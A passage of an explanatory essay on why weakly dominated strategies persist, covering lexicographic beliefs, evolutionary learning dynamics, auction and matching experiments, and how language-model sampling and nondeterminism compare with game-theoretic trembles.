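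The theorem holds only in a "complete" model of the players' beliefs, which is roughly one that includes every cautious belief a player could hold about the other's strategy and beliefs, and at least one belief that isn't cautious. The version of the Clara and David story in which Clara can take a sure 2 instead of playing shows why this matters. Repeated deletion predicts that she turns down the 2 to get 5 at the concert.

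But suppose the model contains only one kind of Clara, who expects David to go to the match and therefore takes the 2. Turning it down would be irrational for her wherever she went next, so David can believe that if she did, she would more likely go to the match. He plans to go there too, which confirms what she expected. Now add a second kind of Clara, who expects David at the concert. She can rationally turn down the 2 and go to the concert, but no Clara can rationally turn it down and go to the match, because that gives her at most 1. If David assumes that Clara is rational, he must now consider the concert infinitely more likely than the match, so he goes to the concert. If Clara foresees this, she turns down the 2.

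Brandenburger and colleagues interpret an incomplete model as describing the context, such as a shared history from which the players have learned which kinds of opponent to expect. In such a context, rational players who assume each other's rationality at every level may choose strategies quite different from those that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies.

### Running out of ranks

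Brandenburger and colleagues also prove a negative result about models that are both complete and continuous, where continuous means roughly that similar types of player have similar beliefs. In such a model, if a player has at least two strategies that really differ, the players can't all be rational and assume each other's rationality at *every* level. This is because each further level requires the player to treat a smaller set of cases as infinitely more likely than the rest. Each distinction uses up a rank on the player's list, and the list is finite.

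This hardly matters for any particular finite game, because deletion stops after some number of rounds and a finite number of levels is enough to justify those rounds. But Brandenburger and colleagues had hoped for a single condition that would justify full deletion in every game, and common assumption of rationality was the natural candidate.

Their theory also limits how sure players can be of each other's caution. In one of their examples, Ann has a strategy that survives repeated deletion, but she can justify it only by ranking two of Bob's actions equally. One is strictly dominated, so only an irrational Bob would play it. The other is sensible for a cautious Bob, and she must rank a cautious Bob playing it above an irrational Bob playing the dominated action. She can rank the two actions equally only if the sensible one might also come from a Bob who has ruled something out, which makes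 him irrational in this theory. If Ann were certain that Bob is cautious, she would have no reason to play the strategy.

Several later papers examine how much of this depends on the details of the model. Brandenburger and colleagues allow only lists in which the beliefs at different ranks don't overlap. Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption*, question this restriction, but the original results, including the impossibility, have counterparts without it. Keisler and Lee (2011), in *Common assumption of rationality*, show that assumption at every level is possible in some complete models that aren't continuous, and that it leads to exactly the strategies that survive full deletion. Each of these models has the same types and beliefs as some continuous model in which assumption at every level is impossible. In the 2023 version of the paper, Keisler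 and Lee explain that the two kinds of model differ only in how much caution a player needs to count as assuming something. Lee (2016), in *Admissibility and assumption*, avoids the choice of model by working directly with players' beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on, and finds that assumption at every level is possible with this approach too.

*Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) shows most directly that players with ranked beliefs can all be cautious and be certain of it, without limiting the number of rounds of deletion. To *assume* something, a player has to take seriously every combination of strategy and belief that fits it. Catonini and De Vito require only that the player take seriously every *strategy* that fits it, since beliefs don't affect payoffs directly. This weaker condition can hold at every level, even in the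 standard model that contains all possible beliefs about beliefs, and it gives exactly the strategies that survive full deletion. The result still holds if it is commonly certain that everybody is cautious.

Some of the remaining difficulties also arise with strict dominance. *Iterated Dominance Revisited* (Friedenberg and Keisler, 2020) constructs a finite game and a complete model in which the usual justification for repeated strict deletion fails. Not every justification for repeated weak deletion needs ranked beliefs. *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (Halpern and Pass, 2009) characterises the surviving strategies with ordinary probabilities and doesn't require a complete model.

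De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, extends cautious belief to games with several moves. Players treat strategies that fit their view of the opponent as infinitely more likely than all others until something contradicts that view. Repeating this reasoning leaves the strategies that survive simultaneous deletion of weakly dominated strategies. De Vito points out that caution can conflict with forward induction, because a strategy that explains an opponent's past moves may be incautious, and the theory then gives priority to caution.

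The choice of procedure can also change the predictions in applied work. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) studies players who underrate what other people's choices reveal about their information. It describes a bet between two players who each have only partial information about which of four states holds, and reports that full weak deletion predicts that only a player who knows that the state is D will bet. Another procedure, which it calls cautious classical rationalizability, makes the same prediction for players who know that the state is A or D, but leaves both choices open for everyone else.

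### Deleting combinations instead of strategies

Another response keeps ordinary knowledge and changes what the analyst deletes. Hillas and Samet (2014), in *Weak Dominance*, argue that iterated deletion fails because it judges strategies by what players know part of the way through the argument. By the end they know more, and a strategy deleted early may no longer be weakly dominated. This can't happen with strict dominance. A slightly adapted version of their example shows the problem:

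| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Mid** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Low** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 4, 2 |

For Column, Y weakly dominates Z, but only because it does better against Low. Once Z is deleted, High and Mid weakly dominate Low, but only because they do better against Y. Once Low is deleted, X weakly dominates Y. Row then plays High or Mid against X and gets a payoff of 1. But if Row knows that Column will play X, Low gives the same payoff as High and Mid, so the reason for deleting Low no longer applies.

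Hillas and Samet therefore delete only what they call flaws, an idea they take from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A flaw pairs a dominated strategy with an opponent's action against which the dominating strategy does strictly better. The first flaw here is Low with Z. Removing it means that Column never plays Z when Row might play Low, though Column can still play Z otherwise.

If Row plays Low, Row can therefore rule out Z. Mid does as well as Low against X and better against Y, so Low with Y is the next flaw. If Column plays Y or Z, Column can now rule out Low. X gives Column a higher payoff than Y or Z against Mid and the same payoff against High, so Mid with Y and Mid with Z are also flaws. The remaining outcomes are High with any of Column's actions, and Mid or Low with X. Row can get anything from 1 to 3, whereas repeated deletion predicted 1. Hillas and Samet prove that the order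 of removal never affects the result, and that for strict dominance the method agrees with ordinary repeated deletion.

In the inspection game, the combination of cheating and inspecting is a flaw. Once it is ruled out, a Column who inspects must be facing a Row who complies, and would do better to trust. Column therefore always trusts, and Row may comply or cheat. Hillas and Samet avoid a contradiction because they use the looser requirement that Samuelson had rejected. Under this requirement, nobody plays a strategy that is weakly dominated given what they know, but some undominated strategies may go unplayed.

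However, knowledge can remove the reason for caution. In the Safe/Exposed game, this method leaves both Safe and Exposed, whereas the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure leaves only Safe. The method therefore does not support the claim that an analyst can ignore Exposed.

Two other proposals make deletion less final or limit how far it goes. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019) demote strategies instead of deleting them, so their procedure retains some information about them. It gives the same result as repeated weak deletion in many economic applications but not in general. Cubitt and Sugden propose a procedure that deletes more than repeated strict dominance does, and argue that it avoids the conceptual problems of repeated weak deletion.

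### Infinitely unlikely mistakes and rare ones

Execution noise avoids Samuelson's contradiction more simply than ranked beliefs do, because players can be certain of each other's intentions and still have a reason for caution. Suppose it is common knowledge what each player *aims* to do and that anyone can slip. Row knows that Column aims to trust, but complies because Column may inspect by mistake. Column knows that Row aims to comply, and trusts as long as Row slips less than half the time.

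But this doesn't justify full iterated weak dominance, because a rare mistake isn't infinitely unlikely. Under the definition De Vito uses, an infinitesimal is smaller in size than 1/n for every whole number n, and zero is the only real number that meets this condition. An error that happens once in a million plays has an ordinary positive probability.

A ranked belief might still be a useful approximation to a small probability. Brandenburger and colleagues use a result that suggests this: if a strategy is best according to a ranked list that leaves nothing out, it is also best according to some ordinary belief with full support. In the inspection game, any positive chance of inspection is enough. In other games the probabilities may have to be extremely small or in particular proportions to each other, and actual noise may not meet these conditions.

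The size of the payoffs is one reason for this. Suppose cheating gives Row 1.001 instead of 1 when Column trusts. A Row with ranked beliefs now cheats, because cheating is better under the top belief and Row never consults the second. Row would cheat even if being caught lowered Row's payoff by a million. But if Column inspects by mistake one time in a hundred, cheating gives Row about 0.991 on average, and complying gives 1. Treating inspection as infinitely unlikely therefore makes Row less careful than the actual error rate would.

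Actual mistakes may also come in a different order of likelihood. In the game with Up and Down, a Row who assumes that Column is rational must treat Right as infinitely more likely than Centre, because Column might choose Right on purpose, if Column expected Up, but would never choose Centre on purpose. This ranking justifies deleting Up. But if Column aims for Left and only slips, Column's reasons for choosing Right don't matter, and Centre may well be the more common slip because it is less harmful. If Column slips to Centre twice in a thousand plays and to Right once, Up is better than Down by 0.001.

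If an analyst knows the error rates, it is best to include them in the expected payoffs and compare the strategies directly. If the analyst knows only that every slip has some small positive probability, it is better to use the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure. Players have a reason to avoid strategies that are weakly dominated in the original game, and later deletions of strictly dominated strategies are safe if slips are too rare to outweigh the payoff differences. In the game with Up and Down, the procedure removes Centre and leaves both of Row's strategies.

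## Whether learning and experience remove weakly dominated strategies

Learning from experience may not remove a weakly dominated strategy, because both players learn. Row doesn't need a theory of mistakes to learn to avoid Exposed. Row could try it, lose 2 whenever Column plays Slip, and gradually switch to Safe, with an incentive proportional to how often Slip occurs. But each slip lowers Column's payoff by at least 1, so Column soon stops slipping, and from then on Exposed and Safe give Row the same payoff.

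### Learning that runs out of lessons

The standard model of this process is replicator dynamics, in which members of a large population of Rows and a large population of Columns meet in random pairs. Each individual always plays one strategy, and a strategy's share of its population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Biologists interpret this growth as reproduction, and economists often see it as imitation of successful people. With two strategies, the logarithm of the odds between them changes at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs.

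Let x be the share of Rows who play Exposed and y the share of Columns who play Slip. Then

rate of change of ln[x/(1 − x)] = −2y

rate of change of ln[y/(1 − y)] = −(1 + 2x).

Suppose both shares start at one half. By the second equation, the odds of Slip fall at least as fast as exp(−t), where t is time, so y is never more than 1/(1 + exp(t)). Over all future time, this bound adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69. The log odds of Exposed therefore fall by at most 2 × ln 2, which takes the odds from one to no less than a quarter. Exposed thus keeps at least a fifth of the population forever.

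The exact share is higher. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that

x(1 − y)²/(1 − x)³

never changes. It equals 1 when both shares are one half, so once Slip has disappeared, x = (1 − x)³. The solution is about 0.318. If Exposed starts at one half, its final share depends on how common Slip was at the beginning:

| Slip's initial share | Exposed's final share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47.3% |
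| 50% | 31.8% |
| 90% | 3.6% |
| 99% | 0.04% |

Exposed always has a final share above zero if it was present at the start. By contrast, if a strategy's payoff were always at least 1 lower than another's, its share would keep shrinking until it disappeared.

*Empirical strategy-proofness* (Velez and Brown, 2019) credits Nachbar (1990) and Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) with observing that simple rules for updating strategies can produce weakly dominated behaviour. The result doesn't depend on the exact formula. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) finds that a strategy may survive imitation if it is weakly dominated only because of another player's strictly dominated strategy, as Exposed is because of Slip.

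### A steady supply of mistakes

Replicator dynamics contains no mistakes, so a defender of the argument from noise could say that Exposed survives only because Slip can disappear. Mutation keeps Slip in the population. Suppose that in each unit of time a small fraction m of each population switches to a random strategy. The economist Cabrales describes a similar source of randomness in earlier models, in which newcomers replace some of the players who leave.

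Slip now settles at the level where mutation adds players as fast as selection removes them. When m is small, this gives approximately

y = m/[2(1 + 2x)].

Selection removes Exposed players at the rate 2y × x(1 − x), while mutation adds them at the net rate m(1/2 − x). Substituting for y makes m cancel:

x(1 − x)/(1 + 2x) = 1/2 − x,

which simplifies to x² + x = 1/2. The solution is (√3 − 1)/2, so Exposed settles at about 36.6% however small the mutation rate is. Halving the rate halves the number of slips, which halves the selection against Exposed, but it also halves the net mutation towards Exposed. The balance stays where it was, though the population takes longer to reach it.

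The logarithmic cost of care gave the same figure earlier, because the two models lead to the same equations. This figure is higher than the 31.8% that remained without mutation, so for a population that starts from equal shares, adding this kind of noise makes Exposed slightly *more* common.

Slip has to stay in the calculation even though it is rare, because without it mutation alone would take Exposed to one half. *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* makes the general point that strictly dominated strategies can affect where the other strategies settle, even though they disappear as the mutation rate goes to zero.

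The outcome does depend on who makes the mistakes. Exposed settles at about 5% if Columns mutate ten times as often as Rows, and at about 49% if the ratio is reversed. An analyst therefore needs to know the ratio of the two error rates, not just that both are tiny.

### Threats in the ultimatum game

The ratio matters even more when a weakly dominated strategy is a threat. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Planning to reject a positive offer is weakly dominated for a responder who cares only about money. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to be imperfect*, study how players learn in this game under constant noise. They point out that believing the responder won't play a weakly dominated strategy is enough for the proposer to make the lowest offer. They add that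 experiments have contradicted this prediction too often for the data to remain in doubt.

Learning can sustain the threat in a small version of the game. The proposer has 4 to divide and can either split it equally, which every responder accepts, or offer 1 and keep 3. If a share r of responders would reject the low offer, it earns the proposer 3(1 − r) on average. An equal split earns 2, so it is better if r is above one third. Once nearly all proposers split equally, responders who would reject a low offer almost never receive one, so selection against them almost stops.

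If both populations also mutate at the same rate, the share of responders who would reject a low offer falls below one third, and proposers switch to low offers. But if responders mutate ten times as often as proposers, there is a stable outcome in which about 47% of responders would reject a low offer and nearly all proposers split equally. Such an outcome exists only if responders mutate at least 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) times as often as proposers. There is always another stable outcome, with low offers and few rejections. When both exist, the starting shares determine which one the populations reach.

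Gale and colleagues argue that the payoffs are likely to make responders noisier than proposers. In the small version with equal splits as the norm, a responder with the wrong plan loses almost nothing, but a proposer who offers 1 loses about 0.41 on average. If players take less care when less is at stake, responders will make more mistakes. They conclude that learning readily leads to outcomes that are Nash equilibria but not subgame perfect.

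The full game has many possible offers, and a two-offer version can mislead. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* confirms that the noisy model has stable outcomes far from the subgame-perfect one, but recommends relating each small game explicitly to the full one. The model also doesn't prove that people reject low offers for this reason. Many responders may prefer getting nothing to accepting an unfair offer, in which case rejecting isn't weakly dominated for them.

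### When noise does remove them

The simplest case in which learning eliminates Exposed is when Column's slips don't become rarer over time, as with the button that sticks one time in a thousand. Without mutation, the log odds of Exposed then fall indefinitely by 0.002 per unit of time, five hundred times more slowly than those of a strategy that always earned 1 less.

Weakly dominated strategies can also disappear if players react strongly enough to small payoff differences. *On the elimination of dominated strategies in stochastic models of evolution* (Kuzmics, 2011) considers large populations whose members sometimes switch to a best reply and sometimes experiment. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a process to eliminate every weakly dominated strategy in the long run. The result depends mainly on how sensitive the speed of learning is to small payoff differences.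 This sensitivity must be above a cut-off, which depends on the number of players.

The Safe/Exposed game shows why a cut-off exists. Suppose one player in ten thousand experiments in each unit of time. If Rows abandon Exposed at a rate equal to the payoff difference, Exposed settles at about 31%. If the rate is instead the *square root* of the difference, Exposed settles at about 0.5%, because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number. As experiments become rarer, Exposed's share stays the same under the first rule and goes to zero under the second. But if a strategy does worse only when two opponents slip at the same time, the payoff difference is proportional to the square of the experimentation rate. Taking the square root then only makes selection proportional to the experimentation rate again, so with more opponents, learners must be more sensitive to small payoff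 differences.

Samuelson reached a related conclusion in 1994 for models of stochastic stability, which describe where a population spends its time as mutations become extremely rare. Weakly dominated strategies can remain in this limit. While every Column plays Usual, a Row who mutates to Exposed loses nothing, so a series of such mutations can move the population away from Safe.

Learning with momentum can eliminate Exposed. In the models of *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012), payoffs speed up or slow down changes in behaviour instead of setting their speed directly. If Row starts with no momentum, the early losses from Exposed set Row moving towards Safe, and Row keeps moving after Slip has disappeared, until Exposed dies out. The result requires this unbiased start. The paper notes that players can develop a bias later, after which only strictly dominated strategies are certain to disappear.

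Other results about noisy learning don't settle whether weakly dominated strategies disappear. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) proves that a broad class of learners eliminates dominated strategies even if random errors of any size affect the payoffs they observe. *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for imitators, provided that the shocks to payoffs are mild. In the first proof, strict dominance supplies a steady push away from the dominated strategy, which eventually outweighs the accumulated noise. With Exposed, the push fades as Slip disappears, while the noise in Row's observations continues, so the same reasoning doesn't show that Exposed dies out.

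### Unconditional sharers without exploiters

Weakly dominated strategies can also survive in larger collections of strategies if the strategy that would punish them is gone. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a tournament in which one player reads the other's written strategy, then decides whether to share a sum equally or take all of it. A language model worked out how each of nine strategies would treat each of the others.

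"Always share" is weakly dominated by four other strategies, which share with cooperators but refuse at least some exploiters. When there are no exploiters and everyone else shares with it, "always share" earns the same as conditional cooperation. Glass points out that nothing then maintains the conditions on sharing, and that every unconditional sharer makes exploitation more profitable for anyone who tries it later. Row's choice of Exposed has the same kind of effect on Column.

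Glass then modelled a population with logit responses at a precision of 20 and found two stable outcomes. In one, reached from 20% of 2,000 random starting points, "always share" holds 16.8% of the population, and the strategy that punishes it by taking from anyone who shares with exploiters falls to 0.8%. In the other, "always share" almost disappears, but a different weakly dominated strategy holds about a third of the population.

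Every strategy keeps a positive share of the population in this model, so the argument from mistakes applies, and Glass takes it as a reason to think that such populations avoid weakly dominated strategies automatically. But his results show that we can infer little from the argument about how common these strategies will be. In the first outcome, "always share" and two of the strategies that dominate it each make up the same proportion of the population to three decimal places.

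### Learning software in auctions

Some learning programs follow the replicator equations almost exactly. One common method, exponential weights, keeps a score for each action. After each round, it adds to each score the payoff that the action gave or would have given. It chooses its next action by applying the logit formula to the scores with low precision. If two such programs play the Safe/Exposed game from equal scores and adjust slowly, the Row program ends up playing Exposed about 32% of the time.

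In a second-price auction, for example, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value weakly dominates every other bid, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they win. Suppose two programs bid for two advertisers, one of whom always values the ad slot more. Once that advertiser's program reliably bids above every bid the other program still uses, all those lower bids earn nothing. Learning from payoffs then doesn't push the losing program towards bidding its advertiser's true value, even though its bids determine what the winner pays.

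In 2022 Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan studied programs of this general kind and found that users in second-price auctions could gain by giving their own program a false value. In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, users did best by giving it their true value. The same year, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz used a different method, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Their programs learned to keep bids low in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. The results therefore depended on the learning rule as well as on weak dominance.

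A program that sees only the results of its own actions may also go a long time without seeing the loss from Exposed. If Column slips one time in a thousand, a Row program that tries Exposed a thousand times has a 37% chance of never seeing the loss. Until it sees the loss, its data give it no reason to prefer Safe. People learn from far fewer trials than this, so they are even more likely to miss it.

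### Why overbidding survives in experiments

In an example from Zhang's *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), a bidder in a second-price auction values the object at $3.50. Bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, and there is no sale if the highest bids tie. The dominant bid is $4. Bidding $7 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, and the bidder then wins but pays more than the object is worth to them.

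Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be any of the eight amounts. Bidding $7 instead of $4 then costs about 56 cents per auction, while bidding $5 costs only about 6 cents. Someone who bids $5 wins five times in eight and makes a profit on four of those five wins. The bidder could not learn from most of these results that the bid was too high.

Zhang notes that Kagel, Harstad and Levin reported in 1987 that people overbid in sealed second-price auctions. Velez and Brown cite ten experiments published between 1980 and 2017, on auctions and several other mechanisms, as evidence that people may persistently choose weakly dominated actions. They trace one explanation to the early auction experiments, including Kagel and Levin's of 1993. Many people didn't play their dominant strategy, but this rarely reduced their payoffs, given how the others behaved.

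A 2007 experiment by James Andreoni and colleagues tested what happens when that risk changes. Groups of four took part in second-price auctions for which the experimenters drew each bidder's value at random. In one version, bidders knew only their own value. In the other, they knew everyone's. The values themselves were the same in both. Velez and Brown reanalysed the data, which cover 300 auctions and 1,200 bids in each version:

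| | Own value known | All values known |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68% | 51% |
| Auctions with a price equal to the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
| Average gap between price and second-highest value | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| The same gap in the last ten rounds | 1.0% | 15.1% |

The gaps are percentages of the average second-highest value. Counting bids within one token of the value as truthful, as the original study did, raises the first row to 77% and 58%.

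When bidders knew only their own value, any overbid could win at a loss, and experience nearly eliminated the effect of errors on prices. When they knew all the values, a bidder with the second-highest value could see that someone else's was much higher. Bidding between the two values carried little risk of a loss unless the top bidder bid unusually low, and it raised the price the winner paid. This overbidding continued to the end of the experiment. Average revenue was 60.7 tokens, 7.4% above the second-highest value, whereas when bidders knew only their own value, it was almost equal to the second-highest value.

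Velez and Brown conclude that the bidders considered losses that had a real chance of occurring but didn't guard against a hypothetical tremble by the others. This contradicts the argument from mistakes as a prediction about people. According to that argument, bidders should not have overbid, because the top bidder could always have slipped and bid too low.

Bidders who were sure to lose tended to bid close to the highest value, so they weren't simply careless. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to spite, since the higher losing bids made the winner pay more. Velez and Brown note that this pattern didn't appear when values were private. A small wish to harm a rival, like the small attraction c in the earlier calculation, influences the choice only if the expected loss from acting on it is even smaller.

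People in other experiments also respond to payoffs. Velez and Brown compared the strategies people chose in 30 sessions from four studies with the alternatives. The chosen strategies would have earned more on average in all 30 sessions, and in 28 after excluding the cases in which people chose a dominant strategy. People avoid mistakes that greatly reduce their payoff much more reliably than mistakes that reduce it slightly.

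### What experience does to the error rate

Experience may not eliminate weakly dominated strategies even if it makes people more precise, because better play by everyone can remove the risk that would have taught people to avoid them. In the logit version of the Safe/Exposed game, the probability of Exposed eventually moved back towards one half as precision rose, because Column stopped making mistakes. Velez and Brown report that the estimated precision of logit players tends to rise as people repeat a game, though not in every experiment. In *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* (2023), they add that models of noisy responses usually predict average behaviour in the final rounds well.

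The auction evidence only partly agrees with this, since the logit model doesn't allow for spite. A 2006 experiment by Timothy Cason and colleagues provides a simpler case. It tested the pivotal mechanism, a method for choosing a public project, with two players who each had two dominant strategies. According to Velez and Brown's figures, one player chose a dominant strategy 74% of the time and the other 71%. More than a quarter of choices were therefore weakly dominated, even though neither player needed to predict the other's choice.

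Telling people that a strategy is dominant makes them more likely to play it, but many still don't. Velez and Brown cite an experiment by Masuda and colleagues in which directly advising bidders that truthful bids were dominant raised the share of truthful bids in a second-price auction from 20% to 47%. Since the advice was correct and following it required no practice, lack of experience can't fully explain the remaining untruthful bids.

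Better feedback may help more. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) compared four ways of dividing a limited supply among people who each have an ideal amount. The intended rule gives everyone the amount they ask for, up to a common limit if the total is too large. In the standard version, people report their ideal amounts once, and telling the truth is dominant. Letting people see what their current reports would lead to, and revise them before the final decision, greatly improved the results without changing the strategic problem. A version in which people reported in turn brought modest improvements, even though it had no dominant strategies.

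### Mistakes in high-stakes matching

People still make weakly dominated choices when the stakes are large. Many systems that assign people to schools or jobs use deferred acceptance. Applicants rank the places they want, the system proposes each applicant to the first place on their list, and places provisionally keep the best applicants and reject the rest. The system then proposes each rejected applicant to the next place on their list. Ranking truthfully is weakly dominant for an applicant, because a rejection by one place never hurts their chances at the next.

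Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer nevertheless found that applicants misreport their preferences in high-stakes systems of this kind, as Zhang notes. Researchers usually can't see what applicants really want, but some choices are hard to explain as honest preferences. Velez and Brown give the example of an applicant who declines to be considered for financial support, even though asking wouldn't affect admission. Other researchers have identified misreports by asking applicants afterwards.

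Velez and Brown report that, across several field studies, such choices are more common among applicants for whom they are less likely to matter. Someone with almost no chance of funding loses almost nothing by not asking for it. This fits the view that people neglect small expected losses, but it doesn't follow that common mistakes cause only small losses, because an applicant who wrongly believes they have no chance may make the same choice and lose a great deal.

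Whether these persistent mistakes affect other people depends on the mechanism. Velez and Brown call a mechanism non-bossy if no one can change the outcome without changing their own payoff. Top trading cycles, a procedure in which people exchange items along chains of mutual requests, is non-bossy if nobody is indifferent between items, but a second-price auction isn't, because a losing bidder can raise the price the winner pays. Velez and Brown prove that if a mechanism is non-bossy and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, every empirical equilibrium leads to the outcome that truthful reports would produce, whatever people know about each other.

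For bossy rules such as the second-price auction, the guarantee can still hold if everyone gives every combination of the others' preferences a positive probability, however small. But Velez and Brown acknowledge that when these probabilities are tiny, the expected loss from a lie can be tiny too, and the guarantee may apply only to behaviour extremely close to equilibrium. They leave open how close it has to be.

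### Making the better choice easier to recognise

So far the weak incentive has been the main explanation for these mistakes, but people also struggle to recognise that one strategy dominates another. Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A strategy is *obviously* dominant if, at every point where the player could depart from it, its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

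An ascending clock auction meets this standard. The price rises continuously and bidders drop out until one is left, who pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder dropped out. Staying in while the price is below one's value yields at least zero, and leaving yields exactly zero. In a sealed second-price auction, a truthful bid may win nothing, whereas a higher bid might win at a price of zero. Someone who only compares the worst case of the truthful bid with the best case of the higher one won't see that truthful bidding is dominant.

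Zhang reports that Li found people played their dominant strategies more often in the clock auction than in the sealed auction, although both lead to the same outcome if everyone plays them. But the clock auction also breaks the decision into a series of simple choices between leaving now and staying for one more step, which could also have helped.

A 2022 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated the effects of different features of a clock auction on bidding errors. In one version, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock that used it to determine the outcome. This version isn't obviously strategy-proof, meaning it doesn't give everyone an obviously dominant strategy, but it removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Letting people bid during the auction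 accounted for another 12%, which wasn't statistically significant, and showing when rivals left accounted for almost 40%.

Zhang takes these results as evidence that comparing neighbouring bids helps people more than obvious dominance does, but acknowledges that people may also have learned from watching the clock. Brown and colleagues likewise found that an obviously strategy-proof version of their rationing mechanism had potential shortcomings, whereas feedback worked well.

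By Li's standard, Safe is obviously dominant because its worst payoff is 2 and the best payoff from Exposed is also 2. A Row who understands the table can see this without reasoning about Column. If Row still plays Exposed, it is more likely because Row doesn't expect Slip or has some small reason to prefer Exposed than because Row failed to see that Safe is dominant. More rounds against a careful Column won't change either of those reasons.

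## How sampling noise in language models differs from trembles

A language model writes by drawing each next word at random from a list of possible words, so the same question can produce a different action each time. This randomness resembles trembles. If the draw can produce every action, the argument from mistakes may apply without assuming that players make physical or mechanical errors. Whether it does depends on how the draw works and on how the model gets from single words to a choice of action.

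### From scores to text

A model builds its text from tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and adds them one by one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding is the procedure that turns these scores into text. The standard method gives token i the probability

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. This formula is known as the softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high temperature spreads it out. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the program simply takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

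Suppose a model plays Column in the Safe/Exposed game and answers with a single token. Its score for Usual is 5 higher than its score for Slip, and no other token has a noticeable chance. The temperature then determines how often it slips:

| Temperature | Probability of Slip | Row's average loss from Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.0045% | 0.00009 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

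Whoever runs the model can therefore choose the error rate, whereas a person can't control an unsteady hand in the same way. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes this slip about 150 times rarer.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods give the discarded tokens a probability of exactly zero. In the example, Usual has a probability of 99.3% at temperature 1, so top-p truncation at 0.9 leaves it as the only option. Column then never slips, and Row's two strategies tie exactly. The same happens at temperature 2, where Usual has a probability of 92.4%.

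In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in five games at ordinary settings, with temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.9. At these settings, a model replying with a single token always gives the same answer if it assigns that answer a probability above 90%. In that case, the first premise of the argument from mistakes, that every action has some chance of happening, is false.

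### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it shouldn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When the Lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, it got 102 different totals.

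A user's scores depend slightly on how busy the server is, because the server processes several users' requests together and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab gives this explanation and argues against a common alternative, that a graphics chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes the variation to batching and describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that removes it.

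This noise doesn't give every action a positive probability. A tiny change in the scores alters a greedy choice only if the top two tokens are nearly tied, and in the example Slip is 5 points behind. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason before answering, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy. A near tie between two harmless words can therefore change the final answer, but the noise still can't produce an action that no line of reasoning supports.

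### Slips in tokens and slips in strategies

Selten attached mistakes to whole strategies or to separate moves, whereas sampling attaches them to tokens. The two amount to the same thing only if a single token settles the action. If the model reasons first, the probability of an action is

Σ P(reasoning) × P(action given that reasoning),

where the sum runs over every text the model might write before it answers. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and each has a one in a thousand chance of being an odd choice. About 39% of answers then contain at least one odd token, but the final action may be the same in all of them, because the model can carry on sensibly after a strange word. A slip can also do more damage than its size suggests. If an early word turns the argument towards Exposed, the later words may defend that conclusion, and the model then picks Exposed almost with certainty.

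In the ascending clock auction that *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) uses to test language models, the price rises in fixed steps, and at each price every remaining bidder chooses to stay or leave. Suppose a model values the object at 20, the price rises by 1 each time, and the model makes the wrong choice 1% of the time. It has to choose "stay" about 20 times, so if its rivals stay in, it has roughly an 18% chance of leaving too early, and it can't come back. If it stays by mistake once the price is above 20, it can leave at the next price, and 99% of the time it does. In a sealed-bid auction, the model makes only one decision. The clock format helps people recognise their dominant strategy, but it also gives a model with a fixed error rate per decision more chances to make a mistake.

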